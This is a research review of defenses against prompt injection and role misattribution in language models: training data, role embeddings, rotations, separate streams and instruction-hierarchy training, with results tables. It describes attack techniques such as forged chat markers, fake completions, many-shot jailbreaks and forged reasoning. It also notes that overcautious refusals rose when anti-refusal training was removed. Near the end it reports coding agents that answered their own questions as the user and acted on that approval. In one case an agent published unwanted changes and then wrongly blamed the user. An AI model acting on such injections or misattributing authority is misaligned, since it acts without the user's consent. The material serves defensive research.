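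Training on the mismatched examples corrected this error. The networks learned to find the latest role word after a marker, and they handled misleading words well. But imitation markers, which had not caused errors before, now did. Messages with both false cues still caused errors nearly as often as before. Three-layer networks behaved similarly.

A developer who tested only for misleading style would have recorded a success. The new error arose because the networks had started to use markers without learning which ones to rely on. Imitation markers had been reliable in pretraining, and no later example contradicted them. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of pretraining data, and a network that had never seen imitation markers identify the speaker correctly might have been less likely to rely on them.

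The researchers then tested whether the pattern holds in a large model, using their question about whether a quoted snippet came from a tool result. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on three kinds of misleading content without markers, and another on four kinds of imitation markers inside tool results. The test used new kinds of misleading content and imitation markers, new tasks, and a new wording of the question. It also included an imitation of Qwen's own chat format, which neither copy had seen in training. The table gives the share of correct answers.

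| Test | Original | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Six other imitation formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle the kind of false cue it was trained on, including forms it had not seen. Training on markers did not help with content, and training on content helped only with some unfamiliar markers.

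This result agrees with the small networks only in that resistance to one cue does not carry over to the other. Content training did not create Qwen's weakness to imitation markers, because the original model already failed every test that used them.

The perfect scores could also come from a shortcut. In the second copy's training examples, the text after an imitation marker was always part of a tool result, so the copy may have learned to attribute any text with odd markers to a tool. That rule gives the right answer in this test but would give the wrong one if a user pasted a programming tutorial containing such markers. Checking this would require examples with imitation markers in user messages.

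### Endless patching, or too few cues at once

Wang and colleagues expect any training setup to produce new shortcuts. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on text whose style contradicts its role label may entirely solve the kind of role spoofing they studied, but they call adding edge cases a brittle solution that does not guarantee a robust rule.

The results so far support their pessimism. Fine-tuning on swapped content removed the reliance on task type, but a reliance on position appeared. SecAlign stopped injections placed at the end of the data, but its models began to ignore user requests that came last. In the small networks, fixing one error exposed another.

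In each case, however, the cue behind the failure never contradicted the role in the training data, so training did not discourage the model from relying on it. System text always came first in Wang and colleagues' examples, SecAlign's injections always came at the end, and no example in the last two phases of the small networks' training contained an imitation marker. The failures therefore show only what happens when researchers vary one or two cues and hold the rest constant, and they leave open what happens when the data vary all the known cues together.

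StruQ tests this in a small, separate experiment with Llama-7B, which compares several training mixtures without the filter or the reserved tokens. Training on added instructions without imitation markers reduced the success rate of attacks with such markers from 29 to 5 percent, and that of attacks combining them with other tricks from 41 to 16 percent. Training on examples with and without these markers reduced the success rate of every attack in this comparison to zero, even though the test used different markers from those in training.

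Transfer from one cue to another was much better here than in Qwen3.5-27B, probably because the tests required different things. Every StruQ attack put an instruction in the data slot, so a model that had learned to ignore instructions there had some protection regardless of the markers' appearance. The Qwen test contained nothing to ignore and required the model to name the source. StruQ's good results may therefore overstate how well its models tell roles apart.

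Across these studies, models generalized well to new examples of a cue they had trained on but poorly to other kinds of cue. After training on four kinds of imitation marker, Qwen made no errors on seven new kinds. If this pattern holds more widely, developers would not need to anticipate every imitation format, but they would need training examples of every kind of cue. Nobody knows how many kinds there are, so it is unclear whether this is feasible.

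Placing the same text in both roles can remove many misleading content cues at once. If each text appears equally often as a user message and as a tool result, its content score is zero, because the text is equally likely in either role. This applies to its topic, length, grammar and any other property, including those the developer never thought of. It also explains why the model in Wang and colleagues' study began to rely on position after their swap. The swap made the content of a message uninformative, but the system message still came first.

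This protection has two gaps. Properties of the slot, such as its place in the conversation, stay the same when the texts are swapped. Cues that appear in none of the texts also remain untested, as imitation markers did in the small networks. Swapping therefore works best on texts that already contain many kinds of misleading cue.

Automated attacks still defeat StruQ and *Meta-SecAlign*. These attacks search for any wording that produces a particular reply, so they may succeed without changing the role the model assigns to the text. That makes them weaker evidence than they seem that defenses will need endless patching, though they do show that preventing misattribution does not fully prevent injection.

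### Crossing the cues in one dataset

*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) combines strong and weak wordings of conflicting system and user instructions. In one example, the system message asks which language a text is in, and the text asks for a summary. Only the strong version of the system message adds a warning not to be affected by other instructions in the text. This separates a message's authority from how forcefully it is worded. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training frontier models, includes impersonation, such as text presented as a list of system instructions.

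A fuller design would be factorial, meaning that it combines every value of each property with every value of the others. The following dataset is an illustration with invented numbers. Each example contains one test passage, and the correct response depends on the passage's real role. Four properties vary independently:

- real role: user or tool
- style: user-like or tool-like
- imitation marker directly before the passage: none, one naming the user, or one naming a tool
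- position within the message: beginning, middle or end

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, or cells. The six cells without any false or imitated cue contain 1,000 ordinary examples each. The other 30 cells contain 200 examples each, so half of the 12,000 examples are ordinary.

| Style | Imitation marker | Cells | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the role | None | 6 | 6,000 |
| Matches the role | Names the real role | 6 | 1,200 |
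| Matches the role | Names the wrong role | 6 | 1,200 |
| Misleading | None | 6 | 1,200 |
| Misleading | Names the real role | 6 | 1,200 |
| Misleading | Names the wrong role | 6 | 1,200 |

The design's value depends on how often each wrong rule would fail during training. For comparison, a narrower dataset of the same size has the same 6,000 ordinary examples, but its other 6,000 are all tool results that end in user-like text.

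| Rule the model might learn | Wrong in the narrow dataset | Wrong in the crossed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Go by style | 50% | 30% |
| Go by the latest marker, real or imitated | 0% | 20% |
| Add up the cues, with 1.5 points for the real marker and 1 each for style and an imitation | 0% | 10% |
| Treat anything unusual as tool output | 0% | 25% |
| Treat anything at the end of a message as tool output, and otherwise go by the real marker | 8% | 17% |
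| Go by real markers only | 0% | 0% |

In the narrow dataset, three wrong rules never fail, so training cannot distinguish them from the correct one. In the crossed dataset, every wrong rule in the table fails on at least 10 percent of the examples. Style still indicates the correct role 70 percent of the time because of the ordinary examples, but it contributes at most 0.85 points, regardless of the passage's length.

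Adding a property with three values would triple the number of cells to 108, and with a few more properties, filling them all would be impractical. Developers would not need to fill every cell if they chose each property at random for every example, independently of the role. Rare combinations would then have few examples, but no single cue would predict the role. Each passage should also appear in both roles, so that unlisted properties are balanced too.

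The design does not vary the order of whole messages. Normally a system message comes first and a tool result follows a tool call, so a model could still use the order as a cue to role. Longer conversations with several user messages and tool results would weaken this cue. Adding general remarks of varying length to the system message would help counter the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

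A dataset like this could also help decide between the two views of patching. Researchers could train one model without the six cells in which style and an imitation marker are both misleading, then test it on those six. If it passed, developers would not need to cover every combination. Researchers could also train another model on all 36 cells and test it with a kind of cue the design leaves out, such as a tool result in the user's own language when all other results are in English. If it failed on one such cue after another, that would support Wang and colleagues' view that patching has no end.

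## Training with a stronger role signal in the input

A role tag is only a few tokens at the start of a message, while the style of every word after it gives the model further evidence about the role. Wang and colleagues suspect that models rely on shortcuts because the tags are too weak a signal. Several groups have therefore tried to mark the role on every token. The software that assembles the input already knows each message's role, so it can supply this mark separately from the text, and text from a user or a web page cannot change it.

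A simplified calculation shows why this could help. Suppose a model adds up evidence about a passage's role, with the real tag worth 5 points and a misleading style worth 0.1 points per word. After 50 words, the style cancels out the tag. If every word also carries a mark worth 0.15 points, the mark outweighs the style however long the passage is. But even a mark that nobody can forge helps only if the model learns to rely on it. In ordinary data the mark and the style agree, so training might leave the mark worth only 0.02 points per word, and the model could still misattribute a long enough passage.

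### A gap in the position numbers

Each token in a transformer's input has a position number, which normally rises by one from token to token. Wang and colleagues leave a gap of size *d* between the system message and the user message, a method they call position-enhanced fine-tuning. If the last system token has number *k*, the first user token gets

k + 1 + d

instead of *k* + 1. With *d* = 512, a system message that ends at position 8 is followed by a user message that starts at 521. Within each message, the numbers still rise by one.

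They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on their harmless examples of user text that a model could read as a request. They tried five gaps from 64 to 1,024 and kept the one with the best validation result, which was 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. For comparison, they tested ordinary fine-tuning and a version that also trained the embeddings of the delimiters, the special tokens around the role name. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. The table shows how often each model resisted the attacks.

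| Model and attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Delimiters also trained | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gandalf summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama, Gandalf ignoring instructions | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama, Tensor Trust extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, Tensor Trust hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma, Tensor Trust extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma, Tensor Trust hijacking | 37% | 37% | 50% |

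Gemma resisted at least 99 percent of the Gandalf attacks with every method. The gap helped most against extraction attacks and much less against hijacking attacks. Training the delimiters never changed a result by more than 5 points, perhaps because the delimiters still mark only the boundary.

On the password task with ordinary inputs, the gap reduced Llama's accuracy slightly, from 98 percent after ordinary fine-tuning to 97 percent with a gap of 256 and 96 percent with a gap of 512. Gemma scored 100 percent throughout. With the gap, answers to general instructions moved no further from the original model's than they did after ordinary fine-tuning.

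For Llama, training on the examples with swapped system and user texts described earlier raised resistance to extraction to 96 percent, more than the gap did. The two methods also work together. Wang and colleagues trained models on the swapped examples, then tested them with general remarks before the task in the system message. Models with a gap resisted more attacks than models without one, and even outperformed models trained on system messages containing such remarks.

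The gap marks a boundary but does not identify a role. Two tokens in the same 600-token message can be more than 512 positions apart, so a large distance does not prove that the speaker has changed. The experiments used one system message and one user message. In a conversation with many user messages and tool results, the model would still need another cue to distinguish them.

### Adding a role vector to every token

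Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, mark the role itself. They add a learned vector to each token's embedding:

xₘ = E_token(tokenₘ) + E_role(roleₘ)

The four roles are system, user, data and output. In a toy example, the embedding of "delete" is (2, 1), the user vector is (0.5, 0) and the data vector is (0, 0.5). The word then enters the network as (2.5, 1) in a user's message and as (2, 1.5) in a web page. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the four vectors add only 16,384 parameters.

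In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on two versions of an instruction dataset, one clean and one with injected instructions made as in StruQ. They also varied whether plain text or special tokens separated the instruction from the data. The table gives the average share of attacks each model resisted, over 17 types of attack that place the injection at the end of the data.

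| Training data | Text labels | Text labels and role vectors | Special tokens | Special tokens and role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.8% | 24.5% | 24.8% | 51.0% |
| With injections | 90.0% | 94.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Training on injections improved resistance by 49 to 75 points. The role vectors improved it by 26 points in one of the four comparisons and by less than 5 points in the others. With clean data, the role vectors helped only when combined with special tokens.

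Thirteen of the 17 attacks are fake completions, so these figures also reflect how models handle imitation markers. Each fake completion adds a made-up answer and then a new request, with text that imitates the role labels. After clean training with special tokens and role vectors, the fake completion closest to the real format still succeeded 60 percent of the time, even though every token of the fake exchange carried the data vector. After training on injections, this attack never succeeded, with or without the vectors.

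The vectors were more useful against injections in unfamiliar places. When the injected text appeared at both the beginning and the end of the data, adding the vectors raised the resistance of a model trained on injections and using special tokens from 82.9 to 90.3 percent. The vectors hardly changed the model's usefulness. With special tokens, its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, went from 72.7 to 72.1 percent with clean data and from 72.3 to 73.8 percent with injections.

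Wu and colleagues also tested more directly whether models use the vectors. With Llama-3-8B models trained on three datasets, they left the text unchanged but gave the data the user vector. Only the last dataset included injections and other attempts to override instructions. The table shows resistance to a simple injection.

| Training data | No role vectors | Correct vectors | Data given the user vector |
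|---|---|---|---|
| General conversations | 64.4% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| Also system messages to follow | 61.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% |
| Also attacks | 83.7% | 87.0% | 76.9% |

The wrong vector lowered resistance by about 6 points in the first two models, which kept most of their advantage over models without vectors. Much of that advantage therefore did not depend on the mark on the injected text. In the model trained on attacks, resistance fell by 10 points, to below the level without vectors. A larger drop is expected if contradictory examples teach a model to rely on the mark, but with 208 test cases, the difference between 6 and 10 points is only about nine answers.

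Giving system text the user vector lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 12 to 15 points. So the models responded to the vectors, but they also used other cues.

### Repeating the mark in deeper layers

A vector added to the embedding may have less influence after many layers of processing. An exploratory experiment with Llama 3 in January 2025 therefore set the role again at every layer except the last. Leaving out an optional step that removes the other role's direction, the update is

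h → h − (h · r) r + γ‖h‖ r

Here *h* is a token's activation vector, *r* is a direction of length 1 for its role, and γ is 0.5. The first change removes *h*'s existing component along *r*, and the second adds a new one equal to γ times the length of *h*. If *h* has length 10, the new component is 5.

The test combined a role mark in the input with many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user's message contains a long invented dialogue that shows an assistant repeatedly misbehaving. These dialogues had both misleading content and imitation role labels in varying formats. The model was fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples that included correct replies to such dialogues.

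Adding more examples of misbehavior to the dialogue normally makes a model more likely to continue the pattern. This likelihood rose more slowly in models fine-tuned with the role vectors than in models fine-tuned the same way without them. Setting the role at every layer worked better than adding it only to the embeddings, but it made the model worse at continuing number sequences, a harmless task that also depends on learning from examples in the input. The experiments measured the probability of given replies, not how often an attack would succeed.

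*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) also inserts role information at every layer. On models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, this improved robustness against gradient-based attacks, the automated attacks that often defeated StruQ, by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 without a significant loss of usefulness. The factor alone does not show how much risk remains, since a fall in attack success rate from 90 to 10 percent and one from 9 to 1 percent are both ninefold.

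### Rotating the data

A network can easily disregard an added vector, because the rest of the embedding is unchanged. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead rotate the whole embedding of every data token by 90 degrees and leave instruction tokens as they are. They split the embedding into pairs of numbers and change each pair as follows:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), for example. The rotation preserves the length of every embedding and the angles between the embeddings of data tokens, so similar embeddings remain similar. It is fixed in advance and adds no parameters.

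The researchers fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples without attacks. The baseline models trained on the same examples, and their inputs had special tokens around the instruction and the data, plus a prompt explaining which was which.

The researchers measured how well a model separates instructions from data by placing an unrelated instruction in the instruction part of an input and, in a separate test, in the data part. A model scores well if it follows the instruction only in the first case, so it cannot get a high score by ignoring everything suspicious. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded, averaged over the models.

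| Test | Baseline | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, injection at the end | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, injection at both ends | 45% | 36% |

These improvements came without any mismatched examples, so a mark can change behavior even when the training data doesn't require the model to use it. The rotation probably has this effect because it changes every number in the embedding. The network has to learn to process rotated embeddings, and it can then treat them differently from the first layer on. But more than a quarter of the StruQ attacks still succeeded.

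Zverev and colleagues also tested Wu and colleagues' role vectors and found that they lowered average attack rates by at most 2 points from the baseline. This conflicts with the 26-point gain that Wu and colleagues measured after clean training with special tokens. The two groups used different models and training settings, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Usefulness was about the same as in the baseline for every model except Mistral 7B, which carried out fewer instructions in the separation test but did slightly better on AlpacaEval.

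ASIDE requires the software to know in advance which tokens are instructions and which are data. This is easy in an email program, where the contents of emails are always data, but a single chat message can contain both a request and a pasted draft. Zverev and colleagues leave general-purpose assistants to future work. They also tested only two roles, though further rotations could represent more.

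### Naming the instruction to carry out

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues at IBM, 2026) presents a notation that uses six reserved tokens to divide the input into segments, each with a type and an identifier. A separate execution block then specifies the instruction to carry out and the data to use.

Suppose the input contains two texts and three instructions: summarize, count the words, and translate. The execution block names the word-counting instruction and one of the texts. The model should count the words in that text and do nothing else, even though the other two instructions have the same type and format.

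LLMON separates authority from role. An ordinary tag identifies who sent a message, and the model must work out which parts to act on. In LLMON, an instruction has authority only if the execution block refers to it. LLMON does not mark every token, so its signal is no denser than that of ordinary tags.

The training data force the model to use these references. Shbita and colleagues took 67,000 ordinary examples and made 133,000 variants with one to three decoy instructions and up to three irrelevant texts. The correct response was the same in every variant of an example. They also included 130,000 examples with an injected instruction in text the model was supposed to read. They fine-tuned two Granite 4.1 base models on 4.4 million examples in total. They then used reinforcement learning, followed by a short round of preference training on about 1,000 pairs of responses to injected tool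 results.

The table compares attack success with that of models trained on ordinary chat templates. The first two rows are public benchmarks, and the rest come from IBM's own security team.

| Attack | 3B, chat template | 3B, LLMON | 8B, chat template | 8B, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in task data | 100% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Injection in tool results | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
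| Red team, injection in data | 97.2% | 15.4% | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| Red team, in the user's message | 82.4% | 62.9% | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| Red team, over many turns | 85.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% | 63.0% |

The security team's injections succeeded far more often than those in the benchmarks, so the lowest figures probably overstate the protection. The smaller improvement in the last two rows is unsurprising, because there the user sends the harmful instruction and there is no boundary between instructions and data to enforce.

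The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the notation. StruQ reduced the success rate of its handwritten attacks to 2 percent or less by training on injections in a much simpler format. A chat-template model that obeys every injection has probably not had comparable training, so much of LLMON's advantage may come from its training examples.

The 3B model's average score on ordinary tasks did not change, while the 8B model's fell from 74.2 to 72.8. Its largest drop was in mathematics, from 84.1 to 79.6. The notation also makes inputs 7 to 15 percent longer.

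Shbita and colleagues also measured attention. In two of the later layers of the 3B model, 86 to 87 percent of the attention on instructions went to the instruction named in the execution block, compared with 26 to 38 percent in the chat-template model. This confirms that the model learned to follow the references, but it is not evidence that references work better than role tags, because the chat-template model had learned a different format.

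### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence with an input resembling a table, with one column for each role and one row for each time step. At every step, the model can read a new token in the user column while writing one in its own. The design is mainly meant to let a model read, think and write at the same time, but it also keeps the roles separate.

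Each stream counts its positions from zero, and each token's embedding includes a learned vector for its stream:

x = E_token(token) + e_stream

A token at step *t* can attend to tokens from earlier steps in all streams, because the model needs this access to answer the user. Separate streams therefore provide a strong label for each token's role, but the network still has to learn what each stream is allowed to do.

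The security experiment used two base models and a version of ASIDE's instruction dataset, again with no attacks in it. The comparison models received the same content joined into one stream. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
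| Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| StruQ attacks, injection at the end | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |

Separate streams roughly halved the success of the StruQ attacks but barely affected Gandalf, where attackers try to extract a password. These results contradict Su and colleagues' argument that user text in its own stream "structurally cannot override system-level instructions".

The single-stream models may also have been a weak baseline. The baseline models for ASIDE, which used special tokens and an explanatory prompt, had an average attack rate of 45.6 percent on the StruQ attacks, close to the result for separate streams. The models differed, so this comparison is rough, but good delimiters might account for much of the benefit.

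The separate streams did not make the models less useful. On a test with checkable instructions, such as a required word count, Qwen2.5-7B followed every instruction in 43.6 percent of prompts, down from 44.4 percent, and Qwen3-4B did so in 49.7 percent, up from 39.6 percent.

Su and colleagues also used this test to compare ways of numbering positions in Qwen3-4B. Separate counters gave the 49.7 percent. Shifting each stream by a fixed distance, which resembles the position gap, gave between 36 and 42 percent depending on the distance. A rotation adapted from ASIDE gave 42.1 percent. Under stricter scoring, the rotation was slightly ahead, at 36.4 percent against 35.9. The comparison measured only instruction following, so it does not show which method best resists attacks.

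### Do models rely on the mark?

Edelman and colleagues criticize the work on role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams for not testing injections with forged special tokens, which spell out a model's real markers. The table shows which methods researchers combined with misleading training examples and which they tested on any kind of imitation marker.

| Method | Misleading examples in training | Imitation markers in the test |
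|---|---|---|
| Position gap | Yes, with swapped system and user texts | No dedicated test |
| Role vectors in the embedding | In some versions | Yes, fake completions |
| Role vectors at every layer (Llama 3) | Yes, invented dialogues | Yes, varying role labels |
| ASIDE | No | Yes, fake completions among the StruQ attacks |
| LLMON | Yes, decoys and injections | Yes, fake completions |
| Separate streams | No | Yes, fake completions among the StruQ attacks |

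The criticism is fair only in a narrow sense, because most of these studies did test text that imitates role labels. However, fake completions usually imitate a generic format, and an imitation of the model's own format may be harder to resist. After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on misleading content, it still failed every test with an imitation of its own format and most tests with other formats.

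The tests that come closest to filling this gap used models without a role mark. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) examines forged turns built from each model's own chat template, using 296 items from three ordinary language tasks. In one condition, the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data. The effect of this instruction varied between models. Where it stopped a plain injection but not a forged turn, removing the reserved token from the untrusted text stopped the forged turn.

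A role mark might be particularly useful when a real special token slips into a web page because of a tokenizer error. An ordinary model would treat that token as a genuine boundary. With role vectors or rotation, the software would still mark the token and everything after it on the page as data. The model would then have two conflicting signals, and which one it followed would depend on its training. None of these studies trained or tested a model on that conflict.

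*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect prevention of prompt injection is mathematically impossible if a model represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces their separation. Rotation and role vectors give instructions and data different representations, but later layers can still mix them. The result does not rule out a very low error rate, so experiments have to determine how far a mark can reduce errors.

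Experiments so far suggest that training examples matter more than the mark. On Llama, training on swapped texts helped more than the position gap, and training on injections helped more than role vectors. The mark's added benefit was clearest in situations that the examples did not cover, such as injections in new positions. With the mark, developers may therefore need fewer kinds of misleading examples.

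A better test would train four versions of one model: with a role mark, with mismatched examples, with both, and with neither. Researchers would then give each marked version the same tokens twice and change only the mark, as Wu and colleagues did when they gave data the user vector. If the model relies on the mark, its response should change whenever the new role calls for a different response. Adding an imitation of the model's own role tags without changing the mark should not change the response.

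## Role training and misattribution in deployed models

The companies behind the most widely used chat models train them to rank instructions by role. Their published methods reward a model for obeying the right instruction, which is not quite the same as recognizing who gave it. The difference matters even without an attacker, because coding agents have written sentences that sound like the user and then acted on them as the user's orders.

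### OpenAI's first training data

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues built two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each into parts. They placed the parts in messages of different rank and trained a model to give the response to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they usually trained it to respond as if it had not seen the lower-ranking message.

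The researchers generated injections for web pages using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded one model for writing injections that confused another. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the examples, along with ordinary data to preserve its general abilities.

The researchers deliberately left three kinds of attack out of training: injections through tools other than the browser, attempts to extract a password from the system message, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. The fine-tuned model still improved on all three, by up to 34 percent, compared with up to 63 percent on the main tests.

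The trained model got worse at handling harmless requests made to look like jailbreaks and simple questions about the system message. Some of the training targets may have encouraged this. In one example, a user asked what the very first message of the chat contained, and the target response falsely said that this was the first message. A model can learn to give such an answer to a type of question without learning anything about roles.

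### Reinforcement learning with automatic grading

OpenAI's 2026 dataset, *IH-Challenge*, ranks system messages highest, followed by developer, user and tool messages. It defines the correct behavior by going down this list and narrowing the set of acceptable responses:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response remains, otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, and Bᵢ is the set still acceptable after those instructions are considered. Suppose the developer requires valid JSON and the user asks for the word "kiwi". One response can do both, so it must be JSON that contains "kiwi". If a tool result then contains an instruction to write plain prose, none of the remaining responses can satisfy it, and the model should ignore it.

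The rule assumes each instruction's role is already known. Read literally, it would also make a model follow an instruction in a web page to link to some site, as long as nobody objected. Wallace and colleagues had trained their model to ignore that same instruction.

Each task in the dataset consists of a higher-ranking message, an empty slot for a lower-ranking one, and a short Python program that checks the reply. The instructions are simple, such as never revealing a PIN, so that a failure reflects the conflict between the messages and not the difficulty of the task. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It writes a message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on whether the program accepted the reply, within a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then answers the final message several times,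 and the program's verdicts determine the reward. The attacks get harder as the model improves.

One group of tasks penalizes the model for refusing harmless requests that an attacker has rewritten to look forbidden. The higher-ranking message permits these requests, for instance by stating that a password is not confidential.

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini this way. The table shows the share of correct replies on tests from outside the dataset.

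| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Tensor Trust attacks, system against user | 86% | 94% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust requests that the system message permits | 91% | 90% |

OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models, usually offering a $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type. They broke GPT-5-Mini on 36.2 percent of tasks and the trained model on 11.7 percent, despite averaging 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against GPT-5-Mini. When the trained model also checked its own replies for violations, the figure fell to 7.1 percent. The tasks came from the dataset, so the result is better evidence of resistance to new attacks than to new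 situations.

Training made the model somewhat worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71 to 66 percent. The trained model also remained vulnerable to attack. When the researchers trained an attacker model against it, the attacker's success rate started low but gradually climbed.

### Better perception or learned suspicion

The researchers always put the attacks in this dataset in the lower-ranking message so that the program could check the reply without knowing what the attack would be. A model could therefore earn high rewards by rejecting attack-like text wherever it appears, the behavior that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

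Looking only at robustness can favor a more suspicious model. In one experiment, removing the training tasks that penalize refusals raised the model's average robustness slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent. But the share of permitted requests it answered correctly fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

The full training set seems to have done more than make the model suspicious. The trained model still carried out 90 percent of the Tensor Trust requests that the system message permitted, so it must take account of what that message allows. This is evidence that it compares instructions, but not that it knows which role each came from, because the user's text stayed in the user message throughout. Results for conflicts between system and developer messages did not change. This is only weak evidence against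 a general improvement in telling roles apart, because a model can identify both roles correctly and still have trouble ranking them.

The missing test is the one that Wang and colleagues used, which puts the same text in the system message as well.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) removes some of the difficulty by using conflicts that need not resemble an attack. It pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a Python version of each to produce the preferred and rejected responses. For example, a system message might ask for a list of words in alphabetical order and the user message for the same list in reverse order. Neither instruction looks suspicious, so the model has to choose between them using the role or some other feature of the slot, such as position. Swapping the two instructions, along with the preferred and rejected labels, would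 keep the model from learning to favor one kind of task. The training set covers only conflicts between system and user messages, in English.

### Injection results for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic publishes less about its training examples. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training sources. Further training then aligned the model with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The card's account of the training process does not identify any examples or rewards for following roles.

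In the card's tests of agents, the largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent.

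Zero successes in 129 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Even that rate would be low, but the result does not show how the model resists. Anthropic's evaluations include its safeguards unless the card states otherwise, and a model may also recognize an attack without identifying its source. In a permissive testbed, the injections by Edelman and colleagues, which imitated a user's message, succeeded every time against Opus 5. The model may therefore resist the attacks in browser tests very well and still depend on style or imitation markers to tell who is speaking.

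### Models that distrust their own reasoning

Ye and colleagues suspect that models make a similar substitution when they resist forged reasoning. Their forgeries worked well against models from late 2025, but they write in a sidenote to *A Theory of Prompt Injection* that the leading closed models can now mostly resist the method. These models "seem to do so by learning to distrust their own reasoning" instead of recognizing that the text came from the user. In Ye and colleagues' paraphrase, the models typically respond that the text does not sound like their own thinking.

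They observed this but give no measurements, and they call it a safety issue without explaining the harm. One plausible harm is to legibility, meaning how well people can follow a model's written reasoning. If plain, recognizable reasoning is easy to forge and the model learns to discount it, training may favor a private shorthand that is harder for outsiders to imitate and to read. The written reasoning might also have less effect on what the model does, so someone monitoring it for signs of trouble would learn less from it.

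Anthropic reports that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. This fits the prediction, but training for efficient reasoning could also explain it more simply, since Ye and colleagues themselves note that such training tends to make reasoning less legible.

Two studies described earlier bear on the claim indirectly. In the prefill study by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, noticing an unfamiliar style did not reliably make Claude models distrust the inserted reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B usually adopted the wrong claims that Chen, Su and colleagues planted in its thoughts. But Qwen2.5-72B is much older than the models Ye and colleagues have in mind, and neither study put forged reasoning in a user's message.

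Researchers could directly test whether a model attributes text by role or by style, using harmless arithmetic problems and a passage of reasoning that contains an error. They would place the passage either in the model's reasoning role or in a user's message, and write it either in the model's usual style or in a different one. If the model goes by role, moving the passage should change how much the model relies on it. If it goes by style, only rewriting the passage should have that effect. The experiment requires inserting text into the reasoning role, so for most closed models the developer would have to run it.

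### Agents that answer for the user

In the reverse error, the model treats its own words as if they had the user's authority. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from late January, when Dwyer, a programmer, was running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with permission prompts turned off.

Dwyer asked the agent to preview a draft article and name its five worst typos. The agent found five real ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the typos and republished the article.

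In the second case, the agent had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, thanked itself, and added that it would check them by hand on another website.

More reports followed. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, April 2026) includes the example of an agent that told itself to "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a graphics processor used for AI, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another example, an agent asked whether it should commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history) and took its own question as approval.

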